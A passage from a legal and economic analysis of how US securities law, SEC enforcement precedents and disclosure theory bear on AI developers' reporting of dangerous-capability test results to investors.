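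Burlington Coat Factory, a clothing retailer, had said it was comfortable with analysts' earnings forecasts. The Third Circuit held that an ordinary forecast does not imply a promise to update investors as circumstances change. It distinguished such forecasts from statements about takeovers and other events that could fundamentally change a company, where investors might reasonably expect to be told of a reversal.

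Later that year, in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats Company* (1997), the Third Circuit found a possible duty to update in a more routine setting. Quaker Oats had repeatedly told investors that its guideline was to keep debt in the "upper-60 percent range" of its total capital. It then borrowed to buy the drinks company Snapple, which raised the ratio to about 80 percent, and its shares fell about 10 percent. The court thought investors could reasonably have expected Quaker to announce any major change in a figure it had stressed so often. A developer that says in every annual report that it keeps its models below a capability threshold would be in much the same position.

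In *Stransky*, the Seventh Circuit refused to recognise a duty to update forecasts. Judge Kanne relied on the wording of Rule 10b-5, under which courts judge a statement by the circumstances in which the company made it. Easterbrook (2001) applied the same principle in *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories*. Abbott filed its annual report on 9 March 1999, and eight days later the FDA sent it a letter threatening action over its manufacturing. Abbott eventually paid a $100 million fine and took 125 products off the market. Investors argued that it should have corrected the report, but Easterbrook answered that Abbott would have needed "a time machine" to describe the letter on 9 March. In his view, Congress had chosen a system of periodic reports, and judges had no authority to require continuous disclosure instead.

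| Appeals court | Duty to update? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| First (Boston) | Possible | Special circumstances, with a clear forward-looking meaning |
| Second (New York) | Possible | A definite, positive projection |
| Third (Philadelphia) | Possible | Ordinary forecasts excluded; may cover fundamental changes or a specific policy the company has repeated |
| Seventh (Chicago) | No, for forecasts | Statements of intent left open |
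| Ninth (San Francisco) | Undecided | None settled |

The Seventh Circuit is the court most hostile to a duty to update, but it has not ruled on whether an AI company must update a promise to pause or to add safeguards. Such a promise is a statement of intent to take a certain action, and Judge Kanne expressly took no view on those. They are also the statements that investors in a frontier developer would most want updated.

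Mendelsohn and Brush report in *Duties to Correct and Update* that some scholars doubt the legal basis for both duties when no other rule requires disclosure. Congress provided in 1995 that the safe harbor for forward-looking statements does not itself create a duty to update them, but left open whether Rule 10b-5 does.

### The position in California

In the Ninth Circuit's *Matthew Roberts v. Foxhollow Technologies, Inc* (2009), a shareholder asked the court to recognise a duty to update. The company had stressed the importance of its senior managers and later dismissed some of them. The court called the duty a "novel question of law" and declined to decide it, because the company had never clearly said the managers would stay. The ruling is unpublished and does not bind later panels.

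The Ninth Circuit's *Weston Family Partnership LLLP v. Twitter, Inc.* (2022) came closer to rejecting a duty to update. The court wrote that companies need not offer "an instantaneous update of every internal development", as quoted in Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Decision Dismissing Investor Class Action Against Social Media*, and feared that such updates would make share prices swing on passing events. A blog post, *Securities Litigation* (2022), read the decision as finding no duty to update statements about product development. That reading may go a little too far, since the court still required disclosure when silence would make another statement misleading.

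For a California developer, a claim like the one in *Alphabet* is probably a greater risk than any duty to update. If the developer states in a May quarterly report that its risk factors haven't materially changed, that is a new statement. Investors therefore don't need to show that the March report was still "alive" in their minds, as they would to prove a duty to update in the Third Circuit.

### What forces a revision anyway

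Whether or not a court recognizes a duty to update, the developer in the example would have to consider both discoveries when it updates its risk factors in its first-quarter report, which a large company usually has to file by 10 May. It would also have to decide whether either discovery was a known uncertainty that it should discuss with its results. Abbott faced less pressure, because the SEC did not require companies to update risk factors in quarterly reports until 2005. In *Gallagher*, the investors' lawyer conceded that no rule required Abbott to describe its regulatory problems in a quarterly report.

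Form 8-K is faster but covers only listed events. Item 4.02 is the closest to a duty to correct. It gives a company four business days to announce that investors should no longer rely on its published financial statements. No similar item covers a mistaken safety test, but a test result can still trigger a report through its consequences. If a customer cancelled a material contract because of the result, Item 1.02 would require the company to report the cancellation and briefly describe the circumstances.

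Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, restricts selective disclosure. A listed company that deliberately gives material information to fund managers, analysts or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must publish the information at the same time. If a senior official discloses it unintentionally, the company must publish it promptly, generally within 24 hours or before the next day's trading opens, whichever is later. The rule doesn't apply to disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential. A developer can therefore show an unreleased result to METR under such an agreement, but it needs to take care when sharing one with a cloud provider that is also a shareholder, as Alphabet and Microsoft are of Anthropic.

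The ban on insider trading also creates pressure to disclose. Companies enforce it by barring employees who know of a material result from trading. After the discovery of 20 March, a developer with hundreds of informed employees might have to keep many of them from selling until it published the finding. Executives can arrange sales in advance under a Rule 10b5-1 plan, but only if they have no material nonpublic information when they adopt it, and they must wait at least 90 days before the first sale.

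A company has the least freedom to delay an update when it is selling shares. Easterbrook wrote that a registration statement, unlike a periodic report, must be accurate whenever the company uses it to sell shares, not just when the company files it. He noted that the company can file an addendum instead of rewriting its annual report.

### A system card during an offering

Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026, 23 days after the company filed it publicly. Anthropic expected trading to begin the next day and the sale to close on 20 November. Liability under Section 11 depends on whether the statement was accurate when it took effect, so anything material that Anthropic learned before 18 November belonged in an amendment.

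Suppose that on 10 November a company in Anthropic's position published a system card reporting that a new model had met the threshold for automated AI research. A risk factor that still warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold would have the same flaw as Alphabet's warning about privacy. The company could argue that the public card had already told investors the truth, but amending the filing would be much safer. An important amendment might also oblige the underwriters to send investors a revised preliminary prospectus and give them time to read it, which could postpone the sale. An executive who wanted to avoid a delay would have a reason to publish the card a few weeks earlier or later.

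How much detail a developer must disclose would still be open to dispute. The Ninth Circuit (2025) ruled that Item 105 did not require Robinhood, an online broker that went public in July 2021, to break down its revenue sources for the quarter that had just ended. A developer could argue by analogy that its risk factors should describe the threshold finding but not every task score.

If the finding arrived after the effective date but before investors had committed to buy, the underwriters would have to tell them before they committed. Under SEC Rule 159, a seller's liability under Section 12(a)(2) depends on what buyers had been told by the time of sale, so a correction the following morning would be too late. If the finding had arrived on 25 November, the prospectus would have been accurate on the dates that determine liability. Dealers must still make a prospectus available for 25 days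 after an offering like Anthropic's begins, in this case until 13 December, and companies usually supplement it if something material changes in that period. Anthropic announced a six-week release delay within that period, on 30 November. Buyers could base a Section 11 claim on the delay only if the facts behind it already existed on 18 November and the prospectus misdescribed or improperly omitted them.

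Under the gun-jumping rules, any forecasts in the system card could also count as an illegal offer of shares. In August 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders while the company's offering was pending. Google then added the interview to its prospectus as an appendix, which made it part of the registration statement. A developer that added a long system card to its prospectus would take on Section 11 liability for every score in it, so its lawyers would probably prefer to remove the forecasts before the card is published.

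### The filing calendar

Capability findings can change several times between filings. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level. Anthropic's count of serious test incidents rose from three to four within six weeks. Either change could have happened entirely between two quarterly reports.

A large, established company whose financial year ends in December reports around 1 March, 10 May, 9 August and 9 November. If a result is equally likely to arrive on any day, the average wait for the next report is

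*W* = (*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*ₙ²) / (2 × 365)

where each *g* is the number of days between one report and the next. The gaps are 70, 91, 92 and 112 days, so the average wait is about 47 days. Under the SEC's proposal for half-yearly reports, the gaps would be 161 and 204 days and the average wait about 93 days.

Anthropic's first reporting gap is longer than usual. Its registration statement already included third-quarter results, so its first regular report will be the annual one. A newly listed company has 90 days after its financial year ends to file that report, which gives Anthropic until 31 March 2027, 133 days after the registration statement took effect. If its newest model is delayed by only six weeks, the delay will be over by mid-January, before the report is due.

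Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) notes that the half-yearly option would be open to all companies that now file quarterly reports, regardless of size. The SEC argues that the option would cut costs, free managers' time and encourage more companies to go public, according to American Legal Blogger's *SEC Proposes Optional Semi-Annual Reporting Regime* (2026). Investor and adviser groups, including the CFA Institute, warned that it would widen information gaps, Almazora reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). Keep It Quarterly, a campaign group opposed to the change, counted more than 200,000 public comments, 99 percent of them against. In *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026, updated in August), the group complained that the SEC was trying to go ahead anyway.

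Many companies might not switch to semiannual reporting. When the United Kingdom stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, fewer than 10 percent of companies gave them up, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*. Analysts would probably press a large AI developer to keep publishing its revenue every three months. But a voluntary earnings release doesn't have to include updated risk factors, so investors could get revenue figures quarterly and news about capability thresholds only twice a year.

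### Dated statements and lasting assurances

The developer in the example could have described its testing in several ways. The table shows what the duties to correct and update would require after each discovery, leaving aside the next quarterly report.

| Sentence in the March report | After 20 March | After 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| "Our models cannot significantly help a novice make a biological weapon" | Correct it | Perhaps update it, if investors could take it as a lasting assurance |
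| "No model has exceeded our biological threshold" | Probably correct it | Nothing |
| "In tests completed on 20 February, our best model scored 41 percent, against a threshold of 50" | Nothing, if the score was right | Nothing |
| "We will keep every model below the threshold until our new safeguards are ready" | Correct the implication that every model is below it now | Perhaps update it |

A disclosure that gives a test's date and score is the safest, because neither better elicitation nor a new model changes what that test measured. Quaker Oats benefited from similarly careful wording. Its chief executive had predicted earnings growth of at least 7 percent for the coming year, but the company later promised 7 percent "over time" in its annual report. The Third Circuit held that the claim over growth failed because of those two words.

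Investors benefit from dated statements of test scores, because a score is easier to check than an assurance. But they can learn very little from the company's silence afterwards. If a developer had to announce when a model crossed the threshold, investors could take several months of silence as a sign that none had. Without that duty, the developer may stay silent whether its models passed every later test or failed one.

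In *Burlington*, the Third Circuit warned that a broad duty to update would lead companies to stop making specific forecasts, leaving investors with only "vague expressions of hope and optimism". This objection is serious for earnings, which change with almost everything a company does, but weaker for capability thresholds. A developer rarely crosses one, usually knows when it has, and could announce it in a sentence. The duty would therefore be closer to reporting a collapsed merger than to revising a forecast every week.

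A developer could give investors this assurance by promising in its annual report to announce any crossing within 30 days. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already sets a 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of certain internal models. If Anthropic repeated that commitment in its filings each year, investors could cite *Weiner* if it departed from the commitment without telling them. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer to keep the promise on the company's website and out of its filings.

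## What SEC enforcement cases show

The SEC can act on a safety promise even if it was made outside a securities filing. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million over a press release and remarks by its chief executive. No public SEC case has concerned a dangerous capability evaluation, so the nearest precedents involve aircraft, drug trials, stolen data and exaggerated claims about AI products. Nearly all ended in settlements, in which the company usually neither admitted nor denied the findings and no judge decided whether the SEC had interpreted the law correctly. The software company SolarWinds fought its case, and a judge dismissed most of it.

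### Safety findings that investors did not hear

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after MCAS, a flight-control system, repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The next month, Boeing's internal Safety Review Board decided that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing. Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022) uses the SEC's order to describe the press release Boeing then wrote. Some early drafts mentioned a software update. Boeing's shares had fallen more than 11 percent, and the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who had complained in an email about playing too much defense, suggested removing the planned redesign from the draft. The final version didn't mention MCAS. It assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", and the shares rose 4.8 percent.

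A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Boeing's lawyers had found an electronic chat in which an employee admitted having "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about MCAS. A separate internal review had found gaps in the certification records, but the reviewers didn't know about the chat. Muilenburg knew about the chat when he told analysts in April that there had been "no surprise or gap" in the certification.

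The SEC (2022) charged both Boeing and Muilenburg, who paid $1 million, with negligence under Section 17(a) of the Securities Act. It could use that section because Boeing had sold bonds several times in 2019 without revising its earlier statements. An AI developer could be in the same position if its safety staff found that a released model's safeguards needed rebuilding, its website called the model as safe as any before it, and the company then sold bonds to pay for data centres. Materiality would be harder to prove than in Boeing's case, where two crashes had killed 346 people and investors clearly cared about MCAS.

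In September 2020, Cassava Sciences announced that an experimental Alzheimer's drug had significantly improved patients' episodic memory, the ability to recall past events. It then raised $260 million, according to Cooley PubCo (2024). The SEC (2024) alleged that a senior vice president had hand-picked the patients behind the memory result, and that the full data showed no measurable improvement. A scientist who had co-developed the drug also received information that let him identify about a third of the patients in the supposedly blinded trial, and he manipulated other results. Cassava paid $40 million, about 15 percent of what it had raised. The vice president and the former chief executive accepted temporary bans on serving as officers or directors of listed companies.

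AI testers discard data too, often for good reasons, such as broken tasks. Suppose a model solves 22 of 40 hacking tasks, or 55 percent, when the threshold is 50 percent. Staff then review the tasks and drop eight as faulty, seven of which the model had solved, so the score falls to 15 out of 32, or 47 percent. Each exclusion might be defensible by itself, but the staff knew how each one would change the score when they made it. Reporting both scores and the reason for the difference would remove most of the legal risk. Blinding also matters when experts grade novices' work, because a grader who knows which novices had the model's help can unintentionally bias the result.

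Kiromic BioPharma, a small Houston company with no revenue, had asked the FDA to allow human trials of its only two products. On 16 and 17 June 2021, the FDA telephoned to say that it had placed both on clinical hold, so no trial could begin until Kiromic fixed the problems. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Kiromic BioPharma, Inc* (2024), the chief medical officer told the chief executive, Maurizio Chiriva-Internati, and recommended prompt disclosure, and he agreed. Eight days later, the company filed a Form S-1 that described a hold as hypothetical, warning of what would follow "If the FDA imposes a clinical hold". Kiromic raised $40 million on 2 July. Before then, it had enough cash for about three and a half months.

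The SEC's order is most useful for its account of how the company miscommunicated the news. Chiriva told the board that the applications were on halt pending more questions from the FDA, which some directors took to mean that the agency was still deciding. The chief medical officer was on the call to give details, but nobody asked for any. Chiriva also didn't forward the FDA's email to the chief financial officer, Tony Tontat, who told investors on a 29 June call that confidence in approval was "very high". Chiriva was on the investor call and didn't correct him. Tontat read the FDA's formal letters in July and urged disclosure, but in August he certified a quarterly report that left out the holds. A press release issued the same day was the first public document to mention them.

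After two anonymous complaints to its hotline, Kiromic hired outside lawyers to investigate, dismissed Chiriva and reported itself to the SEC. The company paid no penalty, while the two executives paid $125,000 and $20,000. An SEC official quoted by Cooley PubCo (2024) called this result "the right balance".

A developer preparing to sell shares could repeat most of these steps. The head of testing might tell the chief executive that a model has crossed a threshold, the chief executive might tell the board that evaluations are continuing, and the prospectus might warn that a model "may" cross one someday. The comparison is weaker on the consequences, because an FDA hold legally stops a trial, whereas a developer writes its own thresholds and can change them. The developer could therefore argue that crossing a threshold didn't commit it to any delay. That argument would be hard to make if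 its filings presented the thresholds as binding.

### Warnings about events that had already happened

In 2019, two years before the *Alphabet* ruling, the SEC penalized Facebook for presenting a known event as a possibility. According to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors About the Risks* (2019), Facebook's warnings stayed hypothetical for more than two years after it discovered the misuse in the Cambridge Analytica case. The $100 million penalty equalled about 16 hours of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

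The SEC also relied on Facebook's assurances to reporters that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Private investors' claim over a similar statement failed because they hadn't adequately alleged intent, but the SEC charged negligence, which doesn't require intent. A developer that tells a journalist "our tests found nothing" therefore faces more legal risk from the SEC than from its shareholders, provided the SEC can connect the remark to a sale of securities or to a misleading filing.

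Pearson, a British educational publisher, paid $1 million in 2021 to settle SEC charges over its disclosures about a data breach. Hackers had already stolen millions of rows of student data when its half-year report described a data privacy incident as a hypothetical risk. The SEC (2021) also objected to a media statement in which Pearson said the breach might include dates of birth and email addresses, when it knew the hackers had taken them. The same statement said Pearson had "strict protections", although it had left a critical flaw unpatched for six months. An AI developer's statement that "the model may have helped testers plan an attack" would be misleading in the same way if the test transcripts showed that it had.

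The SEC took this approach furthest in October 2024. Hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and used the code to enter the systems of companies that had installed the program. Four of those companies settled with the SEC on the same day, for almost $7 million in total. Security Affairs' *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures* lists the penalties, and PYMNTS's *SEC Alleges 4 Companies Downplayed Cybersecurity Incident in Public Disclosures* summarizes what each company had told investors.

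| Company | What it knew | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Hackers had got in twice and taken gigabytes of data | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had read emails and at least 145 shared files | They had accessed a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
| Check Point | Hackers had entered its network | Generic warnings about intrusions | $995,000 |
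| Mimecast | What kind of code the hackers took, and how many encrypted credentials they accessed | An account of the attack without those details | $990,000 |

The SEC's case against Check Point went further than earlier ones, as Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions with Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024) noted. The company's filings acknowledged that intrusions happened from time to time, rather than presenting them as hypothetical, but the SEC faulted the warning as generic and not tailored to the company's risks. By that reasoning, a developer's standard warning about weapons misuse could become misleading once its own tests found a specific weapons capability, even if nobody had misused the model.

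Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the majority of playing "Monday morning quarterback" and relying on immaterial details. They also warned that companies would start crowding their filings with trivial incidents. The National Law Review welcomed the dissent. It had earlier criticized the $2.1 million settlement that the printing company R.R. Donnelley, also the victim of a cyberattack, paid over its disclosure and internal controls.

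The objection is strongest for Avaya and Mimecast, which had told investors about the attacks. It is weaker for Unisys, whose investors couldn't have known that anything had happened. AI testing would make it harder to decide which details to disclose, because it produces so many. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts in its second search for test incidents and ended up with four incidents. If the SEC penalized every omitted detail, the company's lawyers would have no obvious way to decide how much to disclose beyond those four.

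### Claims about what an AI product can do

The SEC's best-known AI cases concern companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers settled such cases, Delphia for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000. Delphia had advertised AI that used its clients' data to choose investments, and it kept making the claim after admitting to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had built no such system. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and couldn't support the description.

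Presto Automation, a listed company, sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. It told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the great majority of orders. For a time it also failed to disclose that the speech recognition came from another company. Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 and paid no penalty, partly because it had cooperated and was short of money.

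In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. Nate was a private company, but the fraud rules also apply to private companies that raise money, so OpenAI's investors could ask the SEC today to investigate a false test result.

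These cases are relevant to dangerous capabilities because some of those capabilities are valuable, so a developer might want to overstate them rather than play them down. Customers who defend computer networks will pay for a model that finds unknown flaws, so a high hacking score can help to sell both the model and the developer's shares. If a developer reports that its model broke into a test network unaided, when in fact a tester supplied a password halfway through, the claim is false in the same way as Presto's. Developers should therefore disclose how much help the model had whenever they publish a score, whether they want the model to look strong or weak.

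### The case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The complaint covered the period from the company's 2018 IPO to December 2020, when it disclosed the attack on its Orion software. The SEC (2023) quoted a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the remote-access system "not very secure" and warned that an intruder could do almost anything without being noticed. Brown's own slides described the company's critical assets as "very vulnerable". The SEC alleged that SolarWinds' filings mentioned only generic and hypothetical risks. The shares fell about 25 percent in the two days after the company announced the attack.

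On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds. He let the SEC continue only with its claims over a "Security Statement" on the company's website (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* called the case the first in which the SEC alleged intentional fraud over cybersecurity disclosures. The law firm had submitted a brief for former government officials who wanted the suit dismissed.

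| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Closest equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Website statement about passwords and access controls | Case continues | A system card with specific claims about safeguards |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts praising security | Dismissed as puffery | "Safety is our highest priority" |
| Risk factors in SEC filings | Dismissed, because the warnings were severe enough | Warnings about catastrophic misuse |
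| First 8-K about the attack | Dismissed, because it conveyed how serious the attack was | An early report of a test incident |
| Procedures for reporting incidents to executives | Dismissed, because two misjudged incidents don't prove a bad system | A test result that staff fail to pass on |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed, because the law covers financial accounting | Protection of model weights |

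SolarWinds wrote the Security Statement for its customers, but Judge Engelmayer held that it was part of the total mix of information because investors could read it too. The statement said that the company enforced strong passwords and restricted access to its systems, while internal documents allegedly showed widespread failures at both. He dismissed the SEC's claims over the general warnings in the securities filings but let its claims over the specific statements on the website proceed. This suggests that a developer gains less than it might hope by putting detailed claims on its website rather than in its filings. System cards have one advantage over SolarWinds' statement because they usually report weaknesses along with strengths.

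The risk-factor part of the ruling is a weaker precedent for California companies, because the Ninth Circuit has been stricter about warnings that omit known events. Engelmayer didn't think two earlier intrusions at customers made SolarWinds's existing warnings misleading. SolarWinds had investigated both without working out that they were connected, whereas Google knew exactly which bug it had found.

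The parties told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case before it went to trial. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and gave up any claim to recover their legal costs, and the SEC can't sue them again over the same conduct. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and says it doesn't necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement doesn't explain what had changed since July. Compliance Week (2025) described such dismissals as common under the Trump administration.

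Other judges can follow Engelmayer's opinion but don't have to. The opinion allowed the website claim to proceed based only on the SEC's allegations, so no court ever decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

### How a finding reaches the people who sign

A company can break SEC rules through poor internal communication even if nothing it published was false. Rule 13a-15 requires listed companies to maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting required information to the people who write and sign filings in time for them to use it.

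In May 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurer, that anyone with a web browser could view more than 800 million images of its customers' documents, some of which showed bank details and Social Security numbers. The company issued a statement that day and an 8-K four days later. Its information security staff had identified the flaw months earlier and hadn't fixed it by the deadline company policy set, but nobody told the executives responsible for the two statements. The SEC charged only a failure of disclosure controls and didn't allege that either statement was misleading. First American paid $487,616 in 2021.

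Blackbaud, which makes software for charities, had the same failure and also made false statements. In July 2020 it announced that a ransomware attacker hadn't accessed donors' bank account details or Social Security numbers. Within days, its technical and customer-service staff learned that the attacker had accessed them, but they didn't tell senior managers. In its next quarterly report, the company still described such a theft as only a possibility. Blackbaud paid the SEC $3 million in 2023.

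The chief executive and chief financial officer have a personal stake in these procedures. With each annual and quarterly report, they certify that the report contains no material misstatement as far as they know, that they are responsible for the disclosure controls, and that they have evaluated how well the controls work. An officer who never heard about a bad test result can honestly certify the report's accuracy on those terms, but may have trouble with the statement about the controls. This counteracts the safe harbor, which favors executives who don't know about a problem. Tontat, Kiromic's finance chief, could not claim ignorance because, according to Caproasia's *United States SEC Settles Kiromic BioPharma Charges*, he had acknowledged that the FDA's letters were material before he signed. Executives who knowingly certify a false report can also go to prison.

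Suppose that on 28 April a member of a developer's red team, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, gets a released model to give detailed help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. The quarterly report is due on 10 May, so the finding has to pass through several people in 12 days.

| Who has it | What that person should do | What could go wrong | Where it happened |
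|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team member | Record the result and which threshold or public claim it affects | Logs it as one more bug to fix | First American |
| Head of testing | Check it and report it upwards | Rates it too low to report | SolarWinds, as the SEC alleged |
| Chief executive and safety officer | Decide what it means for the threshold and the safeguards | Describe it to others as "further testing" | Kiromic |
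| Disclosure committee of lawyers and finance staff | Compare it with the draft report and judge whether it is material | Never hear of it | Blackbaud |
| Chief executive and chief financial officer | Correct the report before certifying it | Sign anyway | Kiromic |

An AI developer may already have a good procedure for the first three rows, because its safety policy requires one. It is less certain that the information then reaches the finance department. Anthropic's chief financial officer, for example, isn't among the people who normally have to approve its Risk Reports. Findings from outside evaluators also need a way to reach finance, since they usually arrive through research staff. Many listed companies ask department heads to sign a short statement each quarter that they have passed on everything the certifying officers should know. Adding the head of testing to the signatories would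 take little effort.

The testers also have to report the red-team finding to the committee before anyone fully understands it. If reproducing the attack takes two weeks, the committee must decide by 10 May based on one successful attempt, with no error rate. It could describe the result as preliminary, or conclude that a single attempt isn't material yet and record why. Either decision would be easier to defend than finding out in June that the testers had been waiting for a cleaner result.

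How much information the controls must collect is disputed. In 2023 the video-game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million, partly because it had no procedure for gathering complaints of workplace misconduct from across the company. It had warned investors that it depended on attracting and keeping skilled staff, and the SEC reasoned that managers couldn't assess that warning without knowing about the complaints. The SEC didn't allege that any filing was misleading. Peirce dissented, arguing that this logic had no clear limit, since almost anything about a workplace can affect whether people stay.

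Her objection partly applies to AI companies, whose risk factors cover nearly everything their models do. But capability findings are a narrower category than workplace complaints, and developers have already defined which capability levels matter to them. Engelmayer's ruling also offers companies some protection, because he refused to infer from two wrong scores that SolarWinds' system for scoring incidents was defective. By the same reasoning, the fact that Anthropic's July search for incidents missed a set of transcripts would be weak evidence of bad controls.

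### Whistleblowers and the agreements they sign

Employees who think a filing misdescribes a test result can take their evidence to the SEC, anonymously if a lawyer represents them. Under a 2010 law, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects if their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. As of 2023, the largest announced award was nearly $279 million.

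A whistleblower award on a penalty the size of Boeing's would be between $20 million and $60 million. Pearson's penalty would yield no award, because it was exactly $1 million and the law requires more than that. An employee who exposed Presto or Kiromic would also have received nothing from those companies' settlements. Leniency for companies that report themselves can therefore eliminate the award for the person whose complaint prompted the report.

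SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. A contract can break the rule even if the company never enforces it. Activision's settlement covered separation agreements that required former employees to notify the company if the SEC asked them for information. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over agreements that allowed departing staff to talk to the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower award.

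OpenAI was also private when whistleblowers complained to the SEC about its agreements in July 2024. In a letter reported by The Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure paperwork. If the allegations are correct, the agreements were more restrictive than Monolith's, which let people speak to authorities. No SEC case over OpenAI's agreements has become public.

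The rule also covers people who aren't employees. In January 2024 a JPMorgan subsidiary paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged its clients from approaching the SEC. A developer that shows unreleased results to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement should therefore exempt reports to the SEC from that agreement.

Protection against retaliation is less consistent. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the 2010 law protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who complain to a supervisor. Anthropic's testers gained that protection when the company listed, but OpenAI's won't have it until OpenAI lists too.

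Both laws concern securities violations or other fraud. If a company's filings accurately describe the danger a model poses, a tester who believes the model is too dangerous to release has no obvious violation to report. California's SB 53 covers part of this gap by protecting certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities, but it doesn't offer them an award.

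### What the present Commission is likely to pursue

Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* reports that lawyers saw the October 2024 dissent by Peirce and Uyeda as a sign of how the SEC's priorities would shift if Donald Trump won the election. Uyeda became acting chairman in January 2025, and Atkins took over in April. That February, the SEC set up a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit with about 30 staff, whose priorities include fraud involving AI and "fraudulent disclosure" about cybersecurity by listed companies. The word "fraudulent" is notable because Pearson, Blackbaud and the four companies that used Orion had all settled charges that required only negligence.

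Atkins has also long been sceptical of large penalties against companies, because the cost falls on shareholders, who may be the people the misconduct harmed. Boeing paid $200 million into a fund for investors harmed by its statements, but some of those investors still owned shares in the company. A Commission that takes this view has reason to pursue executives individually, and a chief executive may worry more about being banned from running listed companies than about a fine the company can easily afford.

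Today's SEC would probably still bring a case like Cassava's, where the company raised money on selected data, or Nate's, and Kiromic's executives would also be at risk. It is much less likely to charge a company whose warning was generic, as Check Point's was, or one whose only fault was that one department failed to pass a finding to another. For an AI developer, hiding a known threshold crossing during a share sale remains dangerous, while carelessly omitting one from a quarterly report carries less risk of SEC action than it did in 2024. This assessment is inferred from the SEC's recent choices and is not stated policy, since Woodcock's October 2026 statement that his main concern was accurate disclosure of material information leaves room for both kinds of case.

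The money at stake in an SEC case is modest. Boeing's penalty was about a fortieth of the $7.8 billion that investors could claim in the Section 11 example, after subtracting losses from other causes. But the SEC can investigate before it files a case. It can subpoena transcripts and internal messages on a suspicion, whereas private investors have to plead a strong case before they see any.

The SEC can also bring a case over a past filing after its priorities change. It generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could bring a case over Anthropic's prospectus until November 2031. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, which would leave a new Commission almost three years to compare the prospectus with the test records.

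## How liability changes the decision to test

In the future, the SEC could compare Anthropic's prospectus only with tests that someone ran and recorded. A developer that fears lawsuits can test more carefully so that its filings are accurate, or it can avoid learning things it would rather not disclose. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for manufacturers and house sellers, and their models show which response is more profitable under different rules.

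### Why silence can reveal a bad result

Suppose investors know that four companies have each tested a model. The companies can stay silent about the results but can't lie about them. The results would make the companies worth 100, 80, 60 and 40. If all four stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 70, for each. The companies worth 100 and 80 would do better by publishing. That would leave two silent companies worth 50 on average, so the one worth 60 would publish too. Only the company worth 40 would stay silent, and investors would know that its result was the worst.

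Economists call this process unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) sets out the argument for sellers who know the quality of their products, and Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year. If the argument held for AI developers, investors would learn every test result without any disclosure rule.

The argument holds only if companies can prove their results cheaply and investors know the results exist. The second condition often fails for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that much of what developers know about their models' performance on internal evaluations remains undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Some of the other nine may have tested and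 withheld the results, while others may not have tested at all.

Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. He answered that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. A company with a bad result can therefore stay silent and look the same to investors as a company with no result.

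### A numerical example

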